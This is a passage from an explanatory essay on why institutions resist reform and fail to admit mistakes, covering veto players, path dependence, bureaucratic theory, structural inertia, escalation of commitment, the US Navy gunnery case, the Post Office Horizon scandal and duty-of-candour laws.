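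Thirty years later, passengers still overpay by 10 million a year, and hardly any of that money makes a working driver better off. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) explains that the price of the asset already includes the future gains, so its owners earn only a normal return. If the council lifts the limit, the extra earnings disappear and the licence becomes worthless, but the driver still owes 200,000. He opposes the reform to avoid this loss, even though the limit doesn't give him an easy living. Being fair to him would mean keeping a limit that is unfair to passengers.

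The Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* traces much of the conflict over Uber to the trap. In New York, a taxi licence sold for more than a million dollars in 2014. Prices collapsed once passengers could order rides from unlicensed competitors by phone, and drivers who had borrowed to buy at peak prices faced ruin. The collapse confirms that the price contained the expected gains and that the last buyers bear the loss. It also shows that a limit on entry can lose much of its force without being repealed.

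The claim that present owners are innocent is more open to dispute. Buyers know that councils sometimes change their minds. If they think there is a one in ten chance each year that the council will abolish the limit, they will pay only about 10,000/(0.05 + 0.10), or 67,000, and earn 15% a year while the limit lasts. The extra 10% compensates them for that risk, so abolition does them no injustice. The trap is hardest to escape where the authorities have led buyers to expect the limit to be permanent.

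Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, thinks the harm from restrictive licensing is usually irreversible. Ireland is an exception, because its government removed the limit on taxi numbers in 2000 after a court ruled against it. Kay accepts that there are good reasons to regulate taxis, since passengers get into a stranger's car and often don't know what the journey should cost. But a council can check drivers and publish fares without fixing the number of cabs.

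### When everyone has to agree

Taxi owners have to persuade the council, but some opponents can block a reform by refusing to agree to it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls an actor a veto player if a change requires that actor's agreement. Some veto players are institutional, such as a president or a second chamber of parliament, and some are partisan, such as the parties in a coalition.

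A hypothetical country taxes fuel at 40 cents a litre, and each veto player accepts any rate closer to its preferred rate than the current one. The table adds four veto players one at a time.

| Veto player added | Preferred rate | Rates it accepts | Rates that all so far accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 70 | 40 to 100 | 40 to 100 |
| Lower chamber | 50 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Upper chamber | 60 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 60 |
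| Small coalition party | 30 | 20 to 40 | only 40 |

Each new veto player can rule out rates but cannot restore those that another has ruled out, so the last column can only shrink or stay the same. The upper chamber makes no difference because it accepts everything the lower chamber accepts. In a summary of the theory, Brown describes such a player as absorbed and adds that veto players who are further apart leave less room for change. By the last row, all four think 40 is the wrong rate, but none of them can change it.

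The outcome also depends on the order of play. With only the first three players, a president who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can get 60 cents, while a lower chamber making the offer would choose 50.

Tsebelis later tested the theory on labour laws that Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties disagreed more produced fewer important laws, as he had predicted. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, credits the theory with covering a wide variety of political systems. But researchers who apply it must decide who held a veto and what they wanted. Anyone who starts with a failed reform can nearly always find somebody who might have stopped it, so the theory is convincing only when the researcher identifies the veto players before looking at the result.

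Veto players sometimes wait years to make a change that would benefit them all, contrary to what this account implies. Rodrik notes that Peru's real wages in 1989 were a third of what they had been in 1987, but the government stabilised the economy only in 1990. He describes a model by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen (1991) in which two groups both suffer from inflation, but whichever gives in first will bear more of the taxes needed to end it. If giving in first costs a group 40 more and each month of inflation costs it 5, it can sensibly hold out for months in the hope that the other group is suffering more, while the other group makes the same calculation.

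### The cost of earlier choices

A reform can also fail because what a country has already built makes change too difficult. This is called path dependence, and it means that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) is the standard account of it in political science.

Set-up costs can block a reform. Suppose a paper land registry costs 10 a year to run, and an electronic one would cost 8 a year plus 30 to build. Over ten years the new registry would save 20 and cost 30, so the government keeps the paper one, although it would choose the electronic one if it were starting from nothing and both cost 30 to build. Learning also favors the old system, because clerks and lawyers have spent years mastering it. North, who also wrote about path dependence, observed that people whose institutions reward piracy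 will put their effort into becoming better pirates. Coordination is another obstacle, because no bank wants to be the first to accept a new kind of deed.

Pierson thinks that politics is especially prone to this. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political* (2008) lists his four reasons: people in politics can achieve little without acting together, institutions are densely packed, those who hold authority can use it to gain more, and politics is complex and opaque. Because of this complexity and opacity, people may not notice that an arrangement is failing, whereas a firm that makes a bad product soon sees its sales fall.

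In a pay-as-you-go state pension system, today's workers pay today's pensioners. If this takes 20% of their wages, and workers who saved for themselves would need to put aside only 12%, the generation that switches has to pay both, or 32%, so that every later generation can pay 12%. An older system has more pensioners with claims on it and should be harder to replace. Britain's earnings-related state pension began only in 1978, and the government cut it heavily in 1986. The United States had been running Social Security since 1935 when George W. Bush proposed private accounts in 2005, and he could not get them through a Congress that his own party controlled. But a British government with a majority also faces fewer veto players than an American president, so the comparison fits Tsebelis's explanation as well as Pierson's.

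A more basic difficulty is that keeping an old arrangement may be the right decision. A government that refuses to spend 30 to save 20 has not made a mistake, even if its land registry is path dependent. Sceptics add that when a switch is worth the cost, somebody will profit by making it. That is reasonable to expect of competing firms, but a country has only one land registry, and no rival can open a better one.

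Path dependence is also little help in predicting when a change will come. In 1955 about five in six Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, although all of Sweden's land neighbours drove on the right. Parliament later decided to switch, and the whole country changed sides on a single morning in September 1967.

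## Why do officials and organisations keep to existing ways?

Voters, lobbyists and veto players mostly act on an institution from outside, but the people who work in it also have reasons to leave it as it is. Some of those reasons are unrelated to protecting their jobs.

### Officials whom nobody can replace

Weber thought bureaucracies last because the public can't do without them. In the text that *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints, he argues that trained staff run so much of daily life that if they stopped working, amateurs could not replace them and chaos would follow. Followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to abolish old rights by destroying the documents that recorded them. Weber called this naive because officials and citizens would keep obeying the rules out of habit.

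Even if an organisation is hard to destroy, it may still be easy to command. Weber noted that officials keep working when an enemy occupies their country, and that the enemy only has to replace the people at the top. Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, but when he resigned, he was surprised to see them carry on as if little had happened. Officials' indispensability therefore explains why revolutionaries often end up keeping the old civil service, but not why that civil service would refuse an order to change. Weber explained such resistance by officials' expertise and secrecy.

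Weber also warned that being indispensable does not make a group powerful. Slaves did the essential work in any economy where free men thought work degrading, but this gave them no power. He left open whether officials were becoming more powerful in the states of his day.

Iraq provides a rough test of Weber's view that trained officials are indispensable. In May 2003 the American-led occupation authority dismissed senior members of the Baath Party from public posts. Many were experienced managers, and ministries then struggled to function, as Weber would have expected. But looters had wrecked many of the same ministries a month earlier, so the dismissals were not the only cause.

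### Elected leaders who stay

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that elections don't stop leaders from becoming permanent. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that every large organisation, however democratic at the start, ends up under the control of a few people.

The process begins when an organisation grows too large for all its members to discuss its decisions. If each of a union's 10,000 members spoke for five minutes, a single discussion would fill 104 eight-hour days, so the members elect delegates and hire officials. These people learn to negotiate, draft motions and manage money, which gives them more experience than a challenger from the ordinary membership. The challenger also has no easy way to reach the members, because the leaders run the union's newspaper and set the agenda for its conferences. A leader who came from the factory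 floor has a strong reason to fight for re-election, since losing would send him back there.

Michels's main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party. This was a demanding test, because the party believed in equality and had tried to keep its leaders under the members' control. If oligarchy developed there, it could probably develop almost anywhere. But one case can't establish a general law, and Michels never specified how much control by leaders counts as oligarchy.

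The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman interviewed more than 400 of its members for *Union Democracy* (1956). Two lasting parties competed for the union's offices, and each was ready to expose the other's misconduct. Local unions that valued their independence had founded the national one, so opponents of the leadership had bases of their own. Printers earned good wages, which made it easier for a defeated officer to go back to the trade. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs that the union's leaders didn't control.

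Lipset and his co-authors still thought that most organisations drift towards oligarchy. The union they studied is a useful exception because its features counter particular steps in Michels's argument. For instance, a second party trains challengers and gives them an audience. But nobody had designed the union this way, and few organisations have members who work odd hours and like each other's company.

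Replacing leaders frequently is not enough to change an organisation's ways. Titus Gregory, who has written about students' unions, notes that between a quarter and a half of their members leave every year. Elected leaders come and go with them and depend on the paid staff to tell them how things work. Power then passes from the kind of leader Michels described to the kind of official Weber described.

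### Do officials want bigger budgets?

The economist William Niskanen assumed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials want the largest budget they can get, because their pay, staff and reputation grow with it.

Suppose a parliament buys road inspections from a single bureau. Each inspection costs 60, and the marginal benefit of the *Q*th inspection is 100 − *Q*, so each one is worth slightly less than the one before. The efficient number is 40, because the 40th inspection is worth exactly what it costs. Forty inspections are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, which leaves the public a surplus of 800.

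Now suppose that only the bureau knows the cost, and that it offers parliament one package to take or leave. Parliament will accept any package worth at least its price, so the bureau can increase output until total benefit equals total cost:

100*Q* − *Q*²/2 = 60*Q*, which gives *Q* = 80

The bureau gets a budget of 4,800, twice the efficient amount. The last 40 inspections cost 2,400 but are worth only 1,600, and this loss of 800 uses up the whole surplus from the first 40. Parliament would be just as well off with no inspections at all. Halving the programme would remove the loss, but the bureau would fight it.

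If each inspection cost only 40, the bureau would stop at 100 inspections, because any more would do more harm than good. Parliament would pay up to 5,000 for those inspections, which would cost 4,000, and the bureau would have no reason to save the other 1,000.

These results depend on the bureau's power to make the only offer. Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in 1983 that legislators can hide how much they would pay and ask for prices at several levels of output. A parliament that learned the true cost and chose the quantity itself would buy 40.

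Officials' motive for seeking larger budgets is also doubtful. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989) studied American federal agencies and found that employees of fast-growing ones earned little or nothing extra. Niskanen later revised his theory so that officials maximise only their discretionary budget, the money left over after they have paid for what the legislature expects.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. Much of a department's money passes through it to others, so if a pensions ministry pays out another billion, its top officials gain little except more to administer. They would rather advise ministers in a small, well-connected office and leave routine work to someone else. From 1988 Britain moved most of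 its civil servants into separate executive agencies, and senior officials largely accepted this, although Niskanen's theory implies they should have resisted losing so many staff. But Margaret Thatcher's government wanted the change, so the officials may simply have been obeying.

James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies care most about autonomy, meaning a task of their own with few rivals or overseers. They will even turn down work that would bring in money. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared drug money would corrupt his agents. If Wilson is right, more money may not win over an agency that objects to a new inspector.

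### Rules that become the purpose

Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), linked officials' caution to the age of their agency. A young agency attracts people who believe in its task and people who want fast promotion. Suppose it has 20 senior posts and each holder stays ten years, so two posts fall vacant every year. If the agency also grows by 10% a year, it adds two new senior posts annually, doubling the openings for ambitious officials. Once growth stops, ambitious people look elsewhere. Those who remain are more likely to be what Downs called conservers, who mainly want to keep what they have.

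The agency also accumulates rules. After each unfamiliar case, officials write down how to handle the next one, which saves effort and prevents repeated mistakes. But they gradually pay more attention to following procedure and less to the result. Changing one procedure also means revising the forms, training and controls that depend on it.

*Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) describes two Toronto studies, one of 389 voluntary organisations and the other of 756 day-care centres. In both, older organisations were more likely to make major changes, the opposite of what we would expect if Downs is right. Both kinds of organisation were fairly new, though, so even the oldest may not have had time to become rigid. Downs was also writing mainly about government bureaus, which don't have to attract donors or parents.

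In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described the "displacement of goals", in which following a rule can replace the goal the rule was meant to serve. A bureaucracy needs officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to respect its rules and rewards those who do with promotion and a pension. To be safe, it instils more respect for the rules than routine cases require. Officials then apply the rules even to cases that nobody foresaw, and believe they are doing their job well.

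Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that his trip to Antarctica had broken his residence, although he had travelled on an American ship as a member of Byrd's expedition.

Later research suggests that security makes officials less rigid, not more. Peter Blau observed two American government offices in the late 1940s and found that officials who felt secure in their positions adapted rules and often welcomed change, while anxious officials kept strictly to procedure. Melvin Kohn surveyed 3,101 American men in 1964 and found those in bureaucratic organisations slightly more open to new experience than other men, which he attributed partly to their job security. Kohn's survey doesn't refute Merton,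 because the rules may still require an open-minded official to refuse Balchen his citizenship papers.

### Why reliable organisations are hard to change

Michael Hannan and John Freeman's 1984 theory of structural inertia applies to firms and charities as well as public offices. They argued that an organisation can become rigid because rigidity helped it survive, even if nobody in it is timid or greedy.

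Customers, investors and members favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Kelly and Amburgey illustrate reliability with Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service. In June 1961 it flew an extra aircraft for one person, and the publicity more than made up for the loss on the flight. Accountability matters most where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, can show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures even when a patient doesn't recover.

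To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure every day, and the fixed roles and standard routines this requires make it hard to change. Hannan and Freeman judge inertia by comparing how fast an organisation can reorganise with how fast its surroundings change. A firm that takes three years to reorganise is slow if its market changes every eighteen months, but quick if its market changes every twenty years.

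They expected inertia to be strongest in an organisation's core, meaning its stated goals, form of authority, main technology and kind of customers. They thought peripheral changes, such as a merger with a similar firm, would be easier and safer.

An industry can become more rigid without any firm in it changing, if flexible firms fail more often. Suppose an industry has 50 rigid firms and 50 flexible ones, and no new firms enter. If 5% of the rigid firms fail each year, and 10% of the flexible ones fail because reorganising disrupts their work, about 30 rigid and 17 flexible firms will remain after ten years, and the rigid share will have risen from 50% to 63%. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, use a formal model to show that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. Real industries admit new firms, however, and the result applies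 less well to government because a ministry seldom has competitors that could drive it out of existence.

Reorganising is disruptive partly because one change forces others. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll give the example of General Motors, which adopted a decentralised structure in 1920 and then had to rework its product policy, coordination and finances to fit. Suppose a hospital changes its patient record system, which forces three departments to alter their procedures, and each of those forces two more to do the same. If every department needs two months, the nine departments spend 18 department-months reorganising. In the paper's model, the total time spent reorganising grows with the number of connections between units and the time each unit takes to respond. Units busy reorganising miss more opportunities, so the organisation has fewer resources and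 a higher risk of failure.

### Does change make organisations fail?

Researchers have tested this prediction on several kinds of organisation.

| Organisations | What changed | Link with failure |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto voluntary organisations | Service area or sponsor | More failures |
| Toronto voluntary organisations | Goals or structure | None found |
| Toronto voluntary organisations | Chief executive | Fewer failures |
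| California savings and loan associations | Three core features | More failures |
| California savings and loan associations | Five other core features | None found |
| US airlines, 1962–85 | Market strategy | None found |
| Finnish newspapers over 193 years | Various features | More failures at first, then a declining effect |

Hannan and colleagues think the research generally supports the theory's basic insights, which seems generous. The theory predicts danger from all twelve core changes in the Toronto and California studies, but only five were associated with more failures. Researchers have also called such a wide variety of features "core" that Hannan and colleagues abandoned the original list of four. Even the positive results may overstate the danger, because an organisation in trouble is more likely to reorganise and might have failed anyway.

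The airline results are harder to interpret. Kelly and Amburgey expected airlines to change strategy more often after an abrupt change in their industry, its deregulation in 1978, but the airlines did not. Kelly and Amburgey count this against the theory. But most people would call an organisation inert if it carries on as before when its surroundings have changed.

The study of 1,011 Finnish newspapers gives the theory its clearest support, because it separates the initial disruption of a change from its later effects. A newspaper's risk of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined. A manager may therefore be right that a reform would improve her organisation, yet have good reason to fear that the organisation wouldn't survive the first year.

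### How to tell inertia from self-interest

Slow change alone doesn't show which theory is right. Hannan and Freeman themselves thought members defend a stable structure partly because it protects their interests. Hannan and colleagues also distinguish delays caused by structure from those caused by politics, the moral value people attach to existing arrangements, and the way organisations learn. They expect most major changes to involve several of these causes at once.

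Comparing changes that staff want with changes they don't can help show whether an office is slow because it is protecting itself or because of its routines. Suppose the town council gives the permit office money for five new clerks. If the office is slow to change only because it is protecting itself, it should hire them quickly. If creating the posts, finding desks and training the clerks takes as long as moving one form online, its routines are probably part of the problem.

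Where and when a delay occurs also helps to distinguish self-interest from inertia. Self-interest should slow the departments that would lose staff or influence, and much of their resistance should come before the final decision. Delay from inertia should come mostly after the decision, in departments that have to coordinate with many others, including those with nothing to lose. Self-interest is a poor explanation if, for example, a ministry merges two divisions and the last office to finish its part of the work is payroll, which keeps all its posts.

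A third way to compare the theories is to look at performance after a reform. Structural inertia theory predicts that performance will fall temporarily even when everyone supported the reform, because people have to learn new routines. Niskanen's theory gives no reason to expect this. But opponents of a reform can also cause a fall by working badly on purpose, so the comparison works only for reforms that had wide support.

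Data on failures alone cannot settle why officials and organisations keep to existing ways. A record that a charity changed its sponsor and closed two years later doesn't show who opposed the change, what they stood to lose or how long each department took. Finding this out requires internal records, which the officials Weber described would be reluctant to release.

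## Why do organisations fail to admit their mistakes?

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier defined a bureaucracy as an organisation that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors". Other organisations get a steady flow of information about their errors, which forces them to adjust. In Crozier's bureaucracy, people respond to a rule that works badly by making it more detailed and more binding.

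### Mistakes that lead to more rules

Crozier's evidence came from two French state bodies. According to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024), he began studying the Paris postal cheque centre in 1954 and the state tobacco factories two years later, and he interviewed people at every level.

In both bodies, rules prescribed almost everything. Competitive exams decided who moved up to a higher category of staff, and seniority decided jobs and transfers within each category. These rules protected staff, because a supervisor who can't reward or punish anyone can't have favourites. To keep favouritism out of the cases that the rules didn't cover, the power to decide them moved up to people who never met those affected. As a result, the people who knew the problems at first hand couldn't make the decisions.

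The rules also isolated each rank from the ranks above and below it. A clerk gained nothing by impressing her supervisor, so she depended on the other clerks, who pressured anyone who broke with the group. Anyone who controlled something the rules could not settle gained unusual power. The maintenance men in the tobacco factories had this power because breakdowns were unpredictable and only they could repair the machines.

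Suppose the cheque centre falls behind every December because each section has a fixed number of clerks. A supervisor can see that one section is swamped while another is idle, but she isn't allowed to move clerks between them. The swamped clerks don't want her to have that power, since she might use it to help her friends. They ask for a limit of 200 cheques per clerk per day. Head office, which knows only that there have been complaints, agrees and applies the limit everywhere. Next December the backlog is worse, and the clerks ask for a stricter limit. Crozier called this kind of process a vicious circle.

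Such an organisation changes only when trouble is serious enough to reach the top. The change then applies everywhere at once, even in offices that had no problem, because an exception would look like favouritism. Crozier therefore expected long periods of stability broken by short crises.

Crozier's argument is partly circular because he defines a bureaucracy as an organisation that can't learn from its errors, which rules out finding one that can. Researchers can test his claim that impersonal rules and central decisions make learning harder, but his sample of two French public bodies is narrow, and he acknowledged that his data were specifically French. Peter Blau had found that officials who felt secure adapted rules more readily, yet Crozier's clerks were very secure and clung to theirs, perhaps because their security came from the rules.

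### Correcting an action without questioning the policy

Organisations can be good at fixing small errors without asking whether the policy behind them is wrong. Chris Argyris, who studied how managers learn, described this in *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977). He compared ordinary correction, or single-loop learning, to a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room is too cold. Double-loop learning would also mean asking whether 68 degrees is the right setting. A parking permit office, for example, might add a clerk at lunchtime without its managers questioning the policy that residents must come to the counter.

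Argyris described a large company that gave up on a failing product after losing more than 100 million dollars. Three plant managers and two marketing officials had known six years earlier that it was a failure. At first they tried to solve the problems by working harder. When they wrote to their superiors, the managers in between softened the message, partly because they had already told top management that the product was promising. Nobody could easily complain about the softening, since that would have meant accusing a colleague. If each of four levels of management removes 30% of a warning's force, only about a quarter of it reaches the top.

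People who later recall that they knew all along may be misremembering. Argyris also had no count of the products that recovered because worried managers worked harder. But his account explains how a company can remain ignorant of something several of its managers know, without anyone telling an outright lie.

In *The Self-Evaluating Organization* (1972), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky imagined an organisation that constantly checked whether its programmes worked and dropped those that didn't. Its members would never know whether they would have the same work next year. They would also have to run a programme with conviction while doubting it enough to close it. Evaluators inside the organisation need the support of the managers whose programmes they judge. If they became strong enough to do without that support, they would soon have policies of their own to defend. The same conflict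 arises when AI companies report on their own incidents.

### Investing more in a failing choice

Barry Staw, an American organisational psychologist, tested whether people stick to a failing choice because they made it themselves. For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he asked 240 business students to play a senior executive at a fictional company. Half of them chose which of its two divisions should get 10 million dollars for research and development. The rest learned that someone else had made this choice. All the students then saw results for the next five years, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. They then divided another 20 million dollars between the two divisions.

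Students who had themselves chosen a division that did badly gave it about 13 million on average. In each of the other three groups, the chosen division got less than 10 million. Students who inherited a failed choice saw the same bad results but gave the division over 3 million less.

Staw argued that people invest more to justify their earlier decision. But the students who chose a division presumably saw promise in it, while many of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other one, so some of the difference may come from honest opinions about the divisions. Spending more on research could also be a sensible response to poor results.

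Later experiments have given mixed results. J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek (1993) found little sign of the effect among 365 people who made marketing decisions. A review of the literature by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012), however, found that people responsible for the first decision tended to commit more.

Evidence from real organisations is rarer. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that the banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. We would expect this if the managers who made the loans couldn't admit that they had failed. But a new manager also has a selfish reason to write off loans quickly, because her predecessor gets the blame and her own later results look better.

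### Continuous-aim gunnery in the US Navy

In 1899, five American warships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship about 1,600 yards away. They hit its sails twice in total. Gunners at the time set the gun at a fixed elevation, waited for the ship's roll to bring the target into their sights, and fired. In 1898, Percy Scott, a British captain, had changed the gearing so that a gunner could raise and lower the barrel fast enough to stay on the target throughout the roll. He also fitted a telescopic sight that the gunner could keep using while the gun recoiled. In 1899 his cruiser scored 56 hits with 70 shots.

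The historian Elting Morison's essay *Gunfire at Sea* describes what happened next. William Sims, an American lieutenant serving off China, learned the method from Scott in 1900. Over two years he sent Washington 13 reports, with scores from British ships and later from American ones. At first nobody answered, and cockroaches ate parts of the filed reports. Sims then sent copies to other officers in the fleet, and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's guns, had to respond. It replied that American guns were as good as British ones, so any fault must lie in how ships' officers trained their men. It also said that continuous aim was impossible.

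The bureau had tested this at the Washington Navy Yard. Five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move it fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the gun stood on solid ground, where the men had to start and stop a heavy barrel. At sea, the barrel's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way as the deck rolls, so the crew has much less work. Sims also had records from ships already doing what the bureau called impossible.

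In November 1901 Sims bypassed his superiors and wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt. The Navy brought him home the following year and put him in charge of target practice, a post he held for more than six years. By about 1905, one gunner could make 15 hits a minute on a target 75 feet by 25 feet at the old range of 1,600 yards, and half of his shots landed in a square 50 inches across.

Morison's comparison exaggerates the improvement because it matches one gunner's best performance against five ships' performance on an ordinary day. Morison was also married to Sims's daughter, and his essay presents Sims as a lone rebel whom the President rescued. Other accounts give more credit to Rear Admiral Henry Taylor, who took over the Navy's personnel bureau in 1902 and wanted Sims in Washington. If those accounts are right, one part of the Navy corrected another, with Roosevelt's support.

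The officers at the Bureau of Ordnance had supplied the guns that Sims was criticising, so their reputations were at stake. But if they had known he was right, they would probably not have relied on a test that any ship's crew could repeat at sea. More likely, they designed a bad test and believed the result because they expected it.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that the system could show losses that had not happened. Postmasters, who ran branches under contract, began complaining almost at once. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known about the problem. Yet the Post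 Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" until Fujitsu replaced the first version in 2010. The second version also showed false losses, and employees of both organisations knew this.

Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales using Horizon's figures, and public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Williams estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people. Thousands more had to pay for losses that did not exist, and some went bankrupt. Thirteen families believe that Horizon drove a relative to suicide. Williams could not make a definite finding about all 13 deaths, but considers a link a real possibility.

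The prosecutions also helped to hide the error. Lawyers probably advised many of the accused to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would usually have meant prison. If Horizon wrongly reported losses at 100 branches, and 80 postmasters paid, 15 pleaded guilty, four lost at trial and one won, the Post Office's files would contain 99 cases in which Horizon appeared to have been right. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

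Each conviction made the fault harder to admit. In 2000, an admission would have meant repairing some software and repaying some postmasters, but ten years later it would have meant accepting that hundreds of people had been wrongly convicted. The students in Staw's experiment had much less at stake when they invested more in a failing division.

Failure to see the error cannot explain everything the Post Office did. In July 2013, outside accountants reported that the Post Office had told them of defects affecting 76 branches. That month its barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu expert had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence, but people already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

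Only a lawsuit forced the evidence into the open. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 of them later sued. The Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors and even asked the judge to step down. In 2019 he accepted the postmasters' main arguments in two judgments. Courts began quashing convictions the next year, but Parliament did not pass a law clearing people in large numbers until 2024, five years after the judgments. Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report* attributes that law to public outrage after a television drama the same year.

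Horizon may not have been the first such failure. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC* describes the case of Narinder Aujla, whose branch used an earlier program called Capture. He covered small losses with his own money. When the losses grew, the Post Office helpline told him to carry them over to the next week, and they grew further. He went to prison in 1998 over a shortfall of £10,000, the year after a consultancy working for another postmaster's lawyers had found faults in Capture. The commission has now sent three Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal.

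It is too early to say how much of the Post Office's conduct was self-protection, because Williams left the detailed evidence of who knew what to later volumes. In July, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the remaining five volumes would appear together and were still "some months away". He has to warn everyone he criticises and consider their replies before publishing them. In mid-November, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still had only the first volume. Criminal charges are further off. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives had interviewed 12 suspects and hoped to have their files ready by late 2027 or early 2028.

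Redress has gone further. By 30 September 2026, about £1.73 billion had gone to more than 14,000 people and 87% of the claims received had been settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. But the Post Office runs the scheme for people who covered false losses with their own money. New Law Journal's *Post Office redress system 'unacceptable'* (2026) reports that, according to MPs, appeals routinely overturned that scheme's offers and raised them significantly. This is Wildavsky's problem in an extreme form, because the organisation that caused the harm decides how much compensation to offer. A new independent review covers people who think they accepted too little.

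Fujitsu had paid nothing towards redress by March 2026. In July, the minister responsible said that the government was seeking a substantial contribution, but that this depended on the inquiry's next report (McDougall, 2026, *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation*).

### Can a legal duty make officials candid?

A duty of candour requires officials to tell the truth about failures, even when the truth damages them or their employer. Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would impose this duty on public bodies and their staff. It is named after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the crowd. Lawless (2026) reports in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons passed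 the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute over whether it should cover the intelligence services. The bill now covers them, with a secure procedure for secret material.

The bill was still at second reading in the House of Lords in early October. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that the bill would make it a crime to breach the duty of candour in an inquiry or investigation, and would create a separate offence of misleading the public. Bereaved families would get legal aid at inquests where a public body is involved, whatever their income. The duty would also extend to some private contractors, and the government's notes give the example of a software supplier in a case like Horizon.

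A duty to be candid with inquiries would have come late for the postmasters, because the government did not announce the review that became the Horizon inquiry until 2020. The offence of misleading the public might have helped earlier, if prosecutors could have proved what officials knew. That would have been difficult while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence.

NHS trusts in England have had a similar duty since November 2014. They must tell patients or their families when care has caused serious harm, and apologise. The Countess of Chester Hospital was under this duty in 2015 and 2016, when consultants suspected that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was harming babies. Managers did not call the police until May 2017. Courts later convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which reported in September 2026, found that the hospital had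 kept parents uninformed for years. Some medical experts dispute the evidence against Letby, but the hospital owed the parents an honest account whether or not she was guilty.

Two law firms' summaries of the inquiry emphasise different causes. According to Tyler's summary, *The Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, the inquiry found that executives silenced the consultants, put the hospital's reputation before safety and obstructed the police for over a year. *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026), by Bond Turner, solicitors for some of the families, includes findings that managers failed to understand what the warnings required and that senior nurses did not accept that the consultants might be right. A duty of candour is aimed at the executives' behaviour, but it can do little about a nurse who sincerely thinks there is nothing to disclose.

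The problem extends beyond Chester. A notice published with the Public Service Ombudsman's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails* announced an investigation in November 2026 into repeated failures by NHS trusts to meet the duty of candour. These cases show that many trusts break the duty, but they don't show whether trusts were even less open before 2014.

Weak penalties may be part of the reason. The maximum fine for a trust that fails to tell a patient about an error is £2,500, and in the first prosecution, in 2020, a court fined a Plymouth trust £1,600 plus costs. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, even the maximum fine would deter only a trust that gained less than £250 by staying silent. Exposure can harm a hospital's reputation far more than the fine harms its finances, but fear of that harm is also a reason to hide the error. The new bill's criminal penalties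 for individuals would change this calculation more than a small fine that a trust pays from public money.

Admitting mistakes may also cost organisations less than they fear. The University of Michigan's hospitals began openly admitting errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims against them fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole decline, but openness evidently didn't cause the surge in claims that hospital lawyers often predict.

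A duty of candour would not have helped Sims, because the officers at the Bureau of Ordnance, as far as anyone knows, reported the result of their test accurately. They needed someone as independent as an accident investigator to point out that the gun was on dry land.

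## Why do reforms that pass often change so little?

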